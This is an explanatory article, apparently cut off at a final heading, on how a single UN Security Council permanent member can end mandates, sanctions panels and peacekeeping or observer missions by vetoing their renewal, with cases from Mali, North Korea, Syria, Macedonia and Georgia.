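# The reverse veto: how one permanent member can end Security Council mandates and monitoring panels by blocking their renewal

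## How Security Council mandates are made, renewed and allowed to lapse

The United Nations Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its 15 members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other ten are elected for two-year terms. The Council acts mainly by adopting resolutions, which it can use to send peacekeepers or observers into a country, impose sanctions that all UN members must apply, set up panels of independent experts to find out who is breaking those sanctions, and authorise aid convoys to cross a border. A resolution that creates a mission or panel also gives it a mandate, which sets out its tasks, its powers and how long it may operate.

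That period usually ends on a stated date. To continue the work, the Council has to adopt another resolution, which any permanent member can defeat by voting against it. A mission can therefore close even if 14 of the 15 members want to keep it. A permanent member's vote that ends a mandate by blocking its renewal is a reverse veto. This matters to people who design international agreements on AI, because such an agreement would need a body to verify that states comply. If that body's mandate has an end date and a state under inspection can block the renewal, that state can end the inspections when the mandate expires.

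### The arithmetic of a vote

Article 27 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, sets the Security Council's voting rules. The UN's *Vote and Majority Required* reproduces the text. Each member has one vote. A procedural decision needs nine votes in favour, from any members. Any other decision also needs nine, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

In practice, the Council does not treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto, although those words, read literally, would require a yes from all five. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to stop it can therefore abstain, and the draft passes if it still gets nine votes. When the Council adopted Resolution 2504, on aid to Syria, in January 2020, one permanent member voted for it and the other four abstained. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, the website where Loraine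 Sievers and Sam Daws update their handbook of the same name, that had happened only three times before, most recently in 1973.

A draft resolution on a matter of substance passes if at least nine members vote yes and no permanent member vetoes it by voting no. A draft that gets fewer than nine yes votes fails without being vetoed.

On 30 August 2023, the Security Council voted on a proposal by France and the United Arab Emirates to renew sanctions in Mali and the panel of experts that monitored them. According to the UN's press summary, 13 members voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained. The draft needed only nine votes in favour, but Russia's vote defeated it. If an elected member had cast the only vote against, the draft would have passed.

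Seven weeks earlier, on 11 July 2023, the Council had voted on a Russian draft to extend UN aid deliveries across the Turkish border into Syria by six months. China and Russia voted for it, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and all ten elected members abstained, as the UN reported. The three votes against did not count as vetoes, because the draft was seven votes short of the nine it needed and would have failed even if the three had abstained. Earlier in that meeting, Russia had vetoed a nine-month extension proposed by Brazil and Switzerland, which had 13 votes in favour. Because a decision needs nine votes, any seven members can block it by withholding their yes votes, while a permanent member can block one alone by voting against it.

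The third tally comes from a vote on adopting an agenda, a procedural matter on which permanent members have no veto. On 12 March 2026 the United States, presiding over the Council, called a meeting on the work of the Iran sanctions committee. Russia objected to the agenda and demanded a vote. *Iran* (2026), published by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that tracks the Council's work, records that eleven members voted for the agenda, China and Russia voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The meeting went ahead, although the same votes would have defeated a draft resolution.

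Council members once argued regularly over which matters were procedural. In the early years the Council often voted twice, first on the "preliminary question" of whether a matter was procedural, and then on the matter itself. Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024) explains that practice gradually settled, and members now accept that matters such as adding an agenda item, convening or suspending a meeting and inviting a speaker are procedural. Sievers and Daws, in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, counted 32 procedural votes up to August 2025, 19 of them about the agenda. Every formal meeting begins with the adoption of the agenda, so this is the natural point for a member to try to stop the meeting.

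In 1949 the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, recommended that the Council treat the establishment of subsidiary organs as procedural. A panel of experts is a subsidiary organ under the Charter (Kapoor 2024, *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees*), but the decision to create or renew one counts as substantive, so a permanent member may veto it. If the Council had followed that recommendation, a resolution that only prolonged a panel would need nine votes and could not be vetoed.

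A permanent member can vote on the future of a sanctions panel even if the panel has reported on that member's conduct. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, under Chapter VI and one paragraph of Article 52. Sanctions fall under Chapter VII, so the requirement does not apply to them. Kapoor notes that a permanent member can use its veto to restrain reporting on its own conduct.

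### From first draft to deadline

The Charter contains almost none of the procedure for renewing a mandate, which has developed through practice. Security Council Report's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026) gives the fullest recent description.

Some weeks before a mandate expires, the penholder, the Council member that drafts and negotiates resolutions on the subject, starts sounding out the other members. Any member may be penholder, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States still hold or share the role on most subjects. China took over as penholder on Afghanistan in 2025, apparently its first time in the role on any subject. The penholder usually talks first to the other permanent members and, on African questions, to the three African members as well. It also consults the government concerned, the UN Secretariat and, for a peacekeeping mission, the countries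 that supply the troops.

A "zero draft" then goes by email to all 15 members. Diplomats meet, often at the penholder's offices, and go through it line by line while their governments send instructions. A typical renewal takes two to three weeks from zero draft to vote. The penholder has some control over the timing. Starting early gives members more time to study the text but also to raise new demands, so a penholder may prefer to start late so that the deadline puts some pressure on members to agree.

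When members seem close to agreement, the penholder circulates the draft under a silence procedure, which treats the text as agreed if nobody objects by a deadline. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), a compendium of the Council's working methods, calls for at least 24 hours of silence whenever possible. Any member, elected or permanent, may request more time or "break silence" by objecting. Unlike a veto, an objection has no legal force, but it normally sends the penholder back to negotiate with whoever objected. Members that stay silent can still vote against the draft. Russia vetoed the Mali draft even though the American ambassador who presided over the vote described it as substantively the same as a text that had just passed the silence procedure.

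The final version of the draft circulates "in blue", a phrase that, according to the UN, comes from a photocopier in the Council's offices that had only blue ink. The Council's working methods call for at least 24 hours between circulation and the vote whenever possible, but Security Council Report observes that the vote usually comes within 24 hours. Another member may put forward a rival draft, as Russia did on Mali and Syria. The Council's rules of procedure give precedence to the draft submitted first.

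Members vote by raising their hands. If a permanent member vetoes the draft, the General Assembly must meet within ten working days to discuss the situation, under an arrangement Liechtenstein initiated in 2022. The Assembly can question the veto in public but cannot turn the rejected draft into a Council resolution.

If members still disagree as the deadline approaches, they can use a technical rollover to allow more time for negotiation. The term has no official definition, but Security Council Report's *“Technical Rollovers” of Security Council mandates* (2020) identifies two usual elements, a short extension and a largely unchanged mandate. In its shortest example, the Council renewed its mission in South Sudan for one day on 15 December 2016, and then unanimously for a year. In September 2021 it extended the mission in Libya for two weeks and then for four months, because Russia objected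 to parts of the British drafts, including the wording on foreign fighters. In March 2026 it extended the mission in Afghanistan for three months. The Council also used a one-month rollover of its operation in Côte d'Ivoire in 2005 to press the parties there towards a peace agreement. Short extensions make field operations harder to run because missions don't know whether they will still exist the next month.

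A rollover is itself a resolution, however, so it needs nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member. In June 2009, the Council tried to extend its observer mission in Georgia by two weeks, but Russia vetoed the extension and the mission expired (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2021).

If no resolution renews a mandate, it ends on its expiry date without any further decision. Sometimes a veto comes early enough to leave time for another attempt. After Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel on North Korea in late March 2024, members kept negotiating for weeks until the panel disbanded, NK News reported. On Syria, the Council had no such time because the authorisation had expired the day before it voted. A panel is fairly simple to wind up because its members are consultants on short contracts, usually of a year. Troops and equipment take longer to move. The UN mission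 that was leaving Mali in 2023 had completed only the first phase of its withdrawal by the end of August.

### What expires and what does not

A sanctions regime has several parts, which can end at different times. The first is the measures themselves, such as arms embargoes, travel bans and asset freezes. A sanctions committee, on which all 15 Council members are represented, oversees the measures and decides by consensus. Most regimes also have a panel of experts, which investigates breaches and reports on them but cannot punish anyone or compel a government to answer its questions. In December 2023, 11 of the 14 regimes had a panel, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023). Field missions and humanitarian authorisations are separate from sanctions, though a country may have all three at once.

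| Layer | Usual lifetime | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions measures | Varies: some open-ended, others expire after about a year | North Korea: no end date. Central African Republic: until 31 July 2025 under the 2024 renewal |
| Sanctions committee | Open-ended; lasts as long as the measures | Angola: 1993 to 2002 |
| Panel of experts | Expires, usually after a year | Central African Republic: until 31 August 2025 under the 2024 renewal |
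| Field mission | Expires, usually after a year | Afghanistan: normally 12 months, three in March 2026 |
| Humanitarian authorisation | Usually expires, after a year or less | Aid across the border into Syria: until 10 July 2023 |

Practice differs most on the measures themselves. Sanctions on North Korea stay in force unless the Council agrees otherwise, as Asia Business Daily's *UN North Korea Sanctions Monitoring Body to Disappear... Russia Exercises Veto* noted, while the panel that monitored them needed a new resolution every year. Some other sanctions carry a sunset clause, which ends them on a stated date unless the Council renews them. China, Russia and the Council's African members have complained that sanctions without such a clause outlast the reasons for them. At a meeting on Sudan in March 2023, China accused unnamed members of setting conditions for lifting sanctions that no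 country could meet. Sunset clauses also have support outside the Council. The International Peace Institute's *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* raised the question of whether a 12-month clause should be the norm, with a clear justification required for any indefinite measure. Sanctions regimes have varied widely in length. According to the UN (2023), the oldest still active, on Somalia, dated from 1992, and the shortest, on Eritrea and Ethiopia, had lasted two days less than a year.

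Sanctions committees have no expiry date of their own. The UN's *Sanctions and other committees* shows that the one on Angola ended when the Council terminated the sanctions. But committees can stall, because all 15 Council members must agree each year on who will chair them.

Expert panels have had short mandates from the start. In 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the Angola committee, proposed two panels with six-month mandates. The usual length is now a year. Some humanitarian permissions are standing ones, unlike the Syrian permission, which needed regular renewal. In December 2022, for example, the Council created a standing exemption to its asset freezes for humanitarian aid.

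When the measures and the panel both have expiry dates, the Council often gives the panel an extra month. It did so for the Central African Republic, according to Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Sanctions*. For Somalia, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2776 (2025)* (2025) authorised enforcement of a trade ban until 13 December 2025 and the panel's work until 13 January 2026. The extra month presumably lets the experts keep working while the Council decides what, if anything, they will monitor. In September 2025 the Council moved the end of the Sudan panel's mandate to 12 October 2026, expressly to align it with the renewal of the measures, the UN (2025) reported.

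Drafters find it convenient to renew sanctions and the panel that monitors them together, but a single veto can then end both, as happened with the Mali draft of August 2023. The North Korea draft of March 2024 covered only the panel, so the veto left the sanctions in force with no panel to report on them.

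## What the reverse veto is, and why expiry dates create it

In 1993 David Caron, an American scholar of international law, used "reverse veto" to describe a different problem, in which a single state could keep Council measures from ending. His article, "The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council", examined why many governments distrusted a Council that had become much more active since the Cold War. The Council imposed sanctions only twice during the Cold War but set up eleven new sanctions regimes in the 1990s, according to Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*.

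*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) restates Caron's point about how Security Council resolutions end. Any permanent member can block a resolution before the Council adopts it. After adoption, if the resolution has no end date, only another resolution can undo it, and any permanent member can block that one too. Caron called this second power a reverse veto. Caron also considered whether a resolution might lapse on its own as a matter of law, and concluded that it does not.

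### Caron's reverse veto and the sanctions on Iraq

The sanctions on Iraq became the leading case. The Council imposed them in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and kept them after the war. MERIP's *Security Council Conflicts Over Sanctions* (1995) describes the peace terms set by Resolution 687 of 1991. Iraq had to give up its weapons of mass destruction under monitoring, accept Kuwait's borders, and return Kuwaiti property and missing people. The resolution also referred to compliance with "all other relevant resolutions". Some Council members took this to include Resolution 688, on Iraq's treatment of its own population, which had no precise criteria for compliance. Governments that wanted to keep the sanctions could therefore always point to a condition Iraq had not met, and a permanent member could keep them in place without persuading anyone else.

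Russia, France and many elected members criticised the sanctions on Iraq and tried to lift them or change them substantially. The United States and the United Kingdom used their vetoes to keep them in force and allowed only minor reforms, according to Global Policy Forum, an organisation that followed the Council's work. The sanctions ended in May 2003, after the United States had invaded Iraq, removed Saddam Hussein and asked the UN to lift them. As Galbraith points out, Caron's reverse veto also protected the resolutions of the first Gulf War from repeal, and the United States later cited those resolutions as a legal basis for the second war.

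Caron proposed that a resolution should contain its own voting rule for termination, so that a large majority of the Council could end the measure and no permanent member could veto the decision. If the rule required twelve of the Council's fifteen votes, a permanent member that wanted to keep sanctions would need three other members to refuse to vote for ending them. The proposal would have given the elected members more power, but it also required each permanent member to give up a veto in advance. Galbraith suggests that a permanent member might sometimes accept this. A state that wants the Council to authorise force, for example, might value the legitimacy of a resolution enough to risk a large majority ending it later.

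The Council can also avoid Caron's reverse veto by letting someone outside the Council end the measure, which Galbraith calls a trigger termination. The clause specifies who may act, on what grounds, and how soon the measure then ends. In 1995 the Council decided that certain sanctions would end a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. In 1999 it decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden for trial. Snapback, the 2015 procedure for restoring sanctions on Iran, let individual states trigger it. Galbraith argues that these clauses are lawful if they protect against arbitrary use and that the Council uses them too little, but would usually require more than one state to invoke them.

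The Council has mostly relied on a simpler device, the sunset clause.

### The same vote with the opposite result

Suppose 14 members want to lift an arms embargo and one permanent member wants to keep it. If the embargo has no end date, that member can keep it in place by vetoing the resolution to lift it, which is Caron's reverse veto. A sunset clause, such as a one-year limit, removes this veto because the 14 can let the embargo expire.

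Now suppose the 14 want to keep the embargo and the permanent member wants it gone. If the embargo has no end date, that member can't lift it alone, because it would need at least eight other votes. But if the embargo has to be renewed, the member can veto the renewal and let it expire.

A permanent member has the same legal power to block a resolution whether or not a measure has an end date. The end date changes what happens if the Council adopts nothing. This shifts the advantage from a permanent member that wants the measure to continue to one that wants it to stop, but it does not bring the Council any closer to majority rule.

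| How the measure ends | If the Council adopts nothing | What one permanent member can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A new resolution ends it | It continues | Keep it in force |
| It expires on a fixed date | It lapses | End it on that date |
| A large majority ends it, with no veto (Caron's proposal) | It continues | Nothing |
| The Secretary-General reports that a condition is met | It continues until the report | Nothing |

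### Three conditions and some hard cases

As the term applies to expiring mandates, a reverse veto requires a fixed end date, a renewal that needs a substantive vote, and a permanent member whose negative vote defeats a draft that otherwise had enough support to pass.

Other events can end or nearly end a mandate without meeting these conditions. A renewal can fail for lack of nine votes. The Council can also renew a mission for an announced final term, which closes the mission by the Council's own decision, although pressure from one permanent member may explain that decision. A host state can force peacekeepers to leave by withdrawing its consent, but this power comes from control of its territory, not from a seat on the Council.

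Threats are harder to classify. If a permanent member threatens to vote no and the penholder shelves the draft, the mandate may end just as it would after a vote. This is a hidden veto, and without a vote there is no public record to count. If members agree on a different text after a veto but before the expiry date, the veto has changed the mandate without ending it.

### How time limits spread

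In 2000, when the sanctions on Iraq were ten years old, the Council began repeatedly putting end dates on new sanctions. On 17 May, it unanimously adopted resolution 1298, which imposed an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, then at war with each other. The United Nations' *Council Calls on States to Prevent Sale, Delivery of Arms to Ethiopia* (2000) gives the full text. Paragraph 16 sets the embargo for twelve months, after which the Council would decide whether the two governments had complied and, accordingly, whether to extend it. Under paragraph 17, the embargo would end at once if the Secretary-General reported a definitive peace settlement.

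Paragraph 16 shows that this resolution's sanctions have an end date, although the International Peace Institute gives them as an example of sanctions without one. The institute also lists twelve-month clauses from the 1990s, including ones on Haiti, Libya and Angola. That list may need checking too, so it is safer to say that time limits became common from 2000 than that they began then.

The embargo ended as its drafters had intended. Arms Control Today's *UN Lifts Arms Embargo on Ethiopia, Eritrea* reported that the Council let it expire in May 2001, after the two countries made peace, and warned that it would act if the fighting resumed. Ending the embargo required neither a vote to lift it nor a veto by a permanent member.

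Sierra Leone came next. On 5 July 2000 the Council banned imports of the country's rough diamonds, which were paying for a rebel war. Fourteen members voted in favour and Mali abstained. Britain had proposed the resolution, and France asked for the amendment that limited the ban to 18 months, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN Bans S Leone Diamond* (2000). The Council would then review the situation, including how far the government controlled the diamond fields, and decide whether to continue the ban. The same resolution created a panel of up to five experts to investigate the trade for an initial four months, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides to Impose Prohibition on Imports of Rough Diamonds* (2000).

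The Council's 1999 sanctions on the Taliban were due to end when the Taliban met a condition, but in December 2000 it added new sanctions with an expiry date. It asked the Secretary-General for a full report on their humanitarian effects at least 30 days before that date, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Wide New Measures Against Taliban Authorities in Afghanistan* (2000). China and Malaysia abstained out of concern for the Afghan people. In March 2001 the Council put a one-year limit on certain sanctions on Liberia. Oette (2002) wrote of "the end of unlimited sanctions" in *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*.

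However, the Council never adopted a general rule, though one of its working groups tried to write one between 2001 and 2003. The group's draft, which the International Peace Institute quotes, said that the Council should impose sanctions for limited periods, renew them if the target had not complied, and lift them immediately once the target had met the conditions. Members could not agree on the provisions about duration and termination. In December 2003 the group's chair, Cameroon's ambassador, reported that more than two years of talks had failed because of a disagreement about the concept that better wording would not have solved.

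The disagreement followed the one over Iraq. The United States and the United Kingdom argued that time limits would weaken the Council's leverage, because a target might expect to get away with doing less than the resolution required. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could extend the sanctions if the target failed to comply. Each side defended the default outcome that would have served it on Iraq. But the United States and the United Kingdom had both sponsored the twelve-month embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, so the positions were not rigid.

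Twelve-month clauses became the most common arrangement. The International Peace Institute found that by 2014, sanctions meant to manage a conflict or protect civilians often had time limits, while those against terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons tended to be indefinite. The sanctions on North Korea still have no expiry date, although Russia proposed annual expiry in 2024. For some other sanctions regimes, including Libya's in 2011, the Council promised a review but set no end date. If members cannot agree at a review, the sanctions continue.

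### The arguments for expiry dates

Supporters of expiry dates rely on several arguments, and these do not apply equally well to sanctions, panels and missions.

Accountability is the most general of them. The Council often gives power to others, such as experts, peacekeepers or states that enforce an embargo, and they may use it badly. Galbraith observes that people who want the Council to renew their mandate have a reason to pay attention to its concerns. Reporting deadlines can also help, by letting members read the evidence before they vote. When the Council renewed its sanctions on the Democratic Republic of the Congo in June 2026, it asked the experts for a final report by 15 June 2027, about two weeks before the sanctions expire, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews DRC sanctions regime* (2026).

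The objection is that this kind of accountability makes the panel answer to each permanent member separately, including one whose conduct it has reported on. If nine Council members could renew the panel and no permanent member could veto the renewal, the experts would still have to answer for their work, but to the Council as a whole.

Of the arguments for expiry dates, Iraq most vividly illustrated the humanitarian one, that sanctions can hurt people who have no influence over their government. The International Peace Institute holds that sanctions should be temporary and proportionate to the threat. If the Council has to vote again each year, the states that want to continue the sanctions must at least defend the harm. However, the Council now usually aims sanctions at named people, companies or commodities, and it customarily includes humanitarian exemptions. These changes reduce the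 harm that expiry dates were supposed to limit, but a ban on diamonds or timber still affects people who live from the trade.

The humanitarian argument also has little force when the expiring arrangement is a panel of experts, because ending a panel doesn't lift any sanctions. When the Council has authorised aid deliveries, letting the authorisation expire may itself hurt civilians. The burdens of a trade embargo therefore don't, on their own, justify an end date for the panel that monitors it or for aid deliveries.

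Circumstances also change, and a measure that made sense during a war may make none after it. In the best example, Ethiopia and Eritrea reached a settlement within the year, and the embargo on them then ended without dispute in the Council. But the settlement might have come after three months or three years, and a fixed expiry date would have suited neither case. The trigger in paragraph 17 would have handled both, without letting any permanent member end the embargo while the war continued. An expiry date also doesn't make the Council stop when circumstances have improved. In December 2013 the Council renewed sanctions on Liberia for another year, although most observers thought they had achieved their original purpose.

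Another objection to expiry dates is that they weaken the leverage of sanctions, because a target with a friend among the permanent members can wait for the sanctions to expire. The Council can extend them only if no permanent member vetoes the extension, so the option to extend doesn't answer the objection when the target has such a friend.

The last argument of principle is that a measure should perhaps continue only with the current Council's consent, because Council decisions bind all UN members and the ten elected members that approved the measure will all have left within two years. This is a good reason to vote again, but it doesn't justify the Council's voting rule, which lets one veto end a measure that the current Council overwhelmingly supports. An expiry date tests the consent of the five permanent members. One can defend this on the ground that the Council cannot enforce much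 against the wishes of a major power, but that is an argument from power, and it would apply equally to Caron's reverse veto.

The strongest argument for expiry dates may also be the practical one. A permanent member that has doubts about a measure is more likely to let it pass if the measure will not last forever. Galbraith compares expiry and trigger clauses to the exit clauses that make states more willing to join treaties. France's amendment on Sierra Leone fits this pattern, although France might have accepted the diamond ban without the amendment. If a mandate could pass only with an expiry date, the right comparison is with no mandate rather than a permanent one.

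Even so, losing a measure matters more now than it did in the 1990s, when the Council created about one new sanctions regime a year and members could hope to replace one that had lapsed. Crisis Group counted only four new regimes over a more recent decade and attributed the reluctance partly to growing rivalry among the permanent members. A measure that expires under those conditions may never be replaced. The International Peace Institute similarly says that indefinite sanctions appeal to members because they would rather keep an existing mandate than risk losing control of the matter.

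### How often renewals fail

Most renewals pass, many of them easily. On 29 June 2026 all 15 members voted to extend the Congo sanctions to 1 July 2027 and their group of experts to 1 August 2027. On 30 November they unanimously extended the panel on Al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, to 31 December 2027, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee* (2026) reported.

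Without a count of every renewal vote, the failure rate for panels can only be estimated roughly. The Council had 11 panels at the end of 2023, most on one-year mandates, so it probably had to decide on a little over 20 panel renewals across 2023 and 2024. Vetoes blocked two of those renewals, a little under one in ten, ending the panels on Mali and North Korea. These two years were chosen because they include both vetoes, so the rate over a longer period could well be lower.

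Even a low veto rate adds up for a body that needs a new vote every year. If the chance of a veto were one in twenty at each renewal, a panel would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals. The real risk varies much more between panels than this calculation assumes. Russia cast both of the vetoes that ended panels in 2023 and 2024, and a panel whose findings trouble no permanent member is probably at little risk. Unanimous votes are also weaker evidence of safety than they look, because members may have removed whatever a permanent member objected to before the vote.

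## Peacekeeping and observer missions ended by one vote

Vetoing the renewal of a field mission can do more harm than closing a panel of experts, which has only a handful of consultants. A mission has troops, patrols and observation posts, and the people living around it may depend on them for safety. China ended a preventive force in Macedonia by veto in 1999, and Russia ended an observer mission in Georgia the same way in 2009. The mission in Bosnia survived a similar dispute in 2002. The force in Lebanon is closing after a renewal that the Council announced would be its last.

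### Macedonia and the Taiwan dispute

Macedonia left Yugoslavia peacefully in 1991, as war was breaking out elsewhere in the federation. In 1992 the Council sent peacekeepers there before any fighting had started, the first time the UN had done so. From March 1995 they formed a separate mission, the UN Preventive Deployment Force (UNPREDEP). Lebamoff (2024), in *What Lessons Can Be Learned from the United Nations Preventive Deployment Mission*, notes that the UN has not repeated the experiment, although many people judged it a success.

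The force watched Macedonia's borders with Albania and with what remained of Yugoslavia. It reported threats to the Secretary-General, and its presence was meant to deter them. In February 1999 it had 1,049 troops, 35 military observers and 26 police (United Nations, 1999). Most of the troops came from the Nordic countries and the United States. They carried out about 400 patrols a week, and the mission cost about $4.1 million a month. In 1998, as fighting spread in Kosovo, a neighbouring Yugoslav province with an Albanian majority, the Council also asked the force to report on arms smuggling. The force had no authority to stop or search smugglers.

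A dispute over Taiwan, unrelated to the border, ended the mission. The Macedonian government that took office in late 1998 inherited a weak economy and hoped for aid from Taiwan, which China regards as part of its territory. Tubilewicz describes the dispute in *Taiwan's “Macedonian Project,” 1999–2001* (2004). On 27 January 1999, Macedonia's foreign minister signed an agreement in Taipei to open diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Four days later, China's ambassador warned that China would break off relations and reconsider its support for extending UNPREDEP unless Macedonia reversed course. Macedonia confirmed the agreement on 8 February, and China suspended relations the next day.

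The mandate was due to expire on 28 February. Critics in Macedonia and abroad said the government should have waited until after the renewal. One minister replied that the timing hadn't seemed important, because the government expected American pressure or China's conscience to prevent a veto. The timing mattered because, if the Council had already renewed the force for six months, China would have had to persuade at least eight other members to close it before the end of August.

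On 25 February, 13 members voted for a six-month extension, China voted against and Russia abstained (United Nations, *Draft Resolution Supported by 13 Members; China Votes Against; Russian Federation Abstains*, 1999). Russia wanted the force to concentrate on monitoring the arms embargo against Yugoslavia. China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, did not mention Taiwan. He said that Macedonia had become stable, that the mission had achieved its original goals, and that the UN was short of money and should spend it where the need was greater, such as in Africa.

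These reasons had some basis. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had reported that the conflict in Kosovo had not yet harmed Macedonia, but he had asked for six more months because he feared that it would, and ending the mission would save roughly $25 million. China had supported earlier extensions, and its ambassador had linked the next one to Taiwan less than four weeks before the vote. Shortly before the Council met, Qin told reporters that "the situation has changed" and that China no longer needed to allow Macedonia's requests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Vows Veto of Macedonia Force Renewal*. Canada's ambassador told the Council that bilateral concerns seemed to explain the veto, though he also blamed Macedonia for provoking the dispute. Qin called the accusations unfounded.

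In January 1997, China had vetoed sending military observers to Guatemala, which also had ties with Taiwan, but it relented two weeks later (Winfield, 1999, *China Vetoes*). Guatemala had reportedly promised to stop supporting Taiwan's attempts to join the UN. Macedonia kept its new ties with Taiwan, and China did not reverse its veto.

### What followed in Macedonia

NATO already had troops in Macedonia, ready to pull international observers out of Kosovo, and diplomats saw them as a possible replacement for the UN mission. According to Tubilewicz, Macedonia's prime minister seemed pleased with the exchange because it brought the country closer to NATO. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a regional security body, also kept a monitoring mission in the capital. But NATO could not replace the UN as a neutral observer of the Yugoslav border because it began bombing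 Yugoslavia in late March.

The bombing also makes it hard to say how much difference the veto made. *How the UN was forced out of Macedonia* (2001), an opinion piece from Yugoslavia: What Should Have Been Done, argues that UNPREDEP could not have stayed even without the veto, since some of the countries that supplied its soldiers were about to bomb neighboring Yugoslavia. Nobody can test that claim, but Annan had himself proposed that the Council review the extension if NATO's plans for the region changed the mission's role. Without the veto, the force might have lasted only a few weeks longer or continued in some other form.

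In early 2001 ethnic Albanian rebels began attacking Macedonian security forces near the Kosovo border. About 250 people died in the conflict and more than 170,000 fled their homes, according to *Macedonia* (Kim 2002), a background report for the US Congress. The parties signed a peace agreement in August, and NATO then sent about 4,500 troops to collect the rebels' weapons. The departed UN force had been about a quarter of that size.

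Fighters and weapons crossed into Macedonia from Kosovo over a border that UN troops no longer watched, and the attacks surprised both the government and foreign observers. In March 2001, Macedonia's UN ambassador came close to blaming the veto for the war when he told The Washington Times (2001) that it would have been "very useful" to have the force then. But specialists on the conflict give little support to the inference that the force would have prevented the war.

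Kim's list of possible causes includes Kosovo's unresolved status, the survival of Albanian armed groups there, smuggling, poverty and ethnic tension, but not the departure of the UN force. Ackermann, in *On the Razor's Edge*, written during the fighting, considers old grievances, rivalry for power, groups with an interest in spoiling progress, and militant nationalism from across the border. She finds the revolt's timing hard to explain, since relations between the communities had been worse some years earlier. Ripiloski (2011), in *Conflict in Macedonia*, blames foreign governments for treating the symptoms and then losing interest, a process he dates from the end of the Bosnian war in 1995. He says the international effort of the early 1990s, including the UN troops, helped keep the peace but was "not necessarily decisive".

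UNPREDEP's mandate also would not have allowed it to stop a column of armed men or search a truck, and when Annan reported in February 1999, it had found no direct evidence of arms crossing the border. Early warning was much of the force's purpose, and it might have given Macedonia the warning it lacked in 2001. But the Council would first have had to renew the force three more times after the vetoed extension, each time with China's acquiescence and while Macedonia still recognised Taiwan.

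The effect on Macedonia's foreign policy is easier to trace. On 18 June 2001, during the insurgency, Macedonia signed a communiqué with China that restored relations and ruled out official ties with Taiwan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2001). Tubilewicz explains that the government thought it would need China's support in the Council if NATO or UN troops were to help restore peace. Disappointment with Taiwan's aid, which fell far short of Macedonian expectations, also contributed, as did a change of government that put critics of the Taiwan policy in charge of the foreign ministry.

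### Georgia and resolution 1808

The mission in Georgia was much smaller, and this time the permanent member that cast the veto had troops in the area under observation. Abkhazia, a region on the Black Sea, broke away from Georgia in a war in the early 1990s. The UN Observer Mission in Georgia (UNOMIG) began work in 1993 and monitored the ceasefire signed the following year. Its observers patrolled a zone closed to all troops, a wider zone closed to heavy weapons, and the Kodori valley. In April 2009 it had 129 military observers, 16 police officers and a budget of about $36 million for the year, according to Security Council Report's *June 2009 Monthly Forecast* (2009).

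In August 2008 Russia and Georgia fought a short war over the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Russia then recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another breakaway region, as independent states, while nearly every other government continued to regard them as part of Georgia. Russia now rejected the name of the UN mission "in Georgia", because the mission patrolled in Abkhazia. The Council put off the problem by extending the mandate twice, in October 2008 and February 2009, for four months each time. Russia voted for both resolutions. Each cited resolution 1808 of April 2008, in which the Council had reaffirmed Georgia's territorial integrity.

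In May 2009 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposed new security arrangements. His report called UNOMIG only "the Mission", and its title listed resolution numbers where earlier reports had named Abkhazia. Some Council members questioned his right to change the title without their agreement. France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States negotiated for two weeks but failed to agree on a new mandate.

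The Council met on the evening of 15 June, about six hours before the Georgia mission's mandate ran out. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Mandate of Georgia Mission* (2009) shows that the draft resolution would have extended "the United Nations mission" until 30 June. Its sponsors had dropped the mission's disputed name but still cited resolution 1808. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, offered an extension to 15 July that would refer to all relevant resolutions without giving their numbers. The Council voted only on the sponsors' draft. Ten members voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China, Libya, Uganda and Viet Nam abstained.

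The literal difference between the two proposals was tiny. Russia was offering the observers more time than the sponsors were, and "all relevant resolutions" would presumably have included resolution 1808. France said it could not understand why Russia would end a mission over a reference it had accepted twice. But both sides had come to treat a mention of 1808 as a position on whether Abkhazia belonged to Georgia. Arms Control Today's *Russia Vetoes UN Mission in Georgia* reported that the Russian foreign ministry called the extension "useless" because it did not treat Abkhazia as independent. Georgia regretted the closure but preferred it to a resolution that left out its territorial integrity, according to Civil.ge's *Russia Vetoes UN Georgia Mission*. A senior Abkhaz official had said the week before that Abkhazia would rather lose the mission than accept another reference to the earlier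 resolutions.

Russia's vote ended the mission, but the sponsors also chose to put forward a text that Russia had told them it would not accept. China, which abstained, complained that members should have used the remaining hours to negotiate. Observers on patrol could ignore the disagreement about status, but because the mandate expired every few months, the Council had to either settle it or find wording that avoided it at each renewal. Under an open-ended mandate, the patrols could have continued during the dispute.

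The British ambassador pointed out that Russia was a party to the conflict. The Charter's rule on abstention by parties to a dispute arguably fits an observer mission better than it fits sanctions, but no speaker in the UN's summary of the meeting argued that Russia had to abstain.

### Observers who could not cross the line

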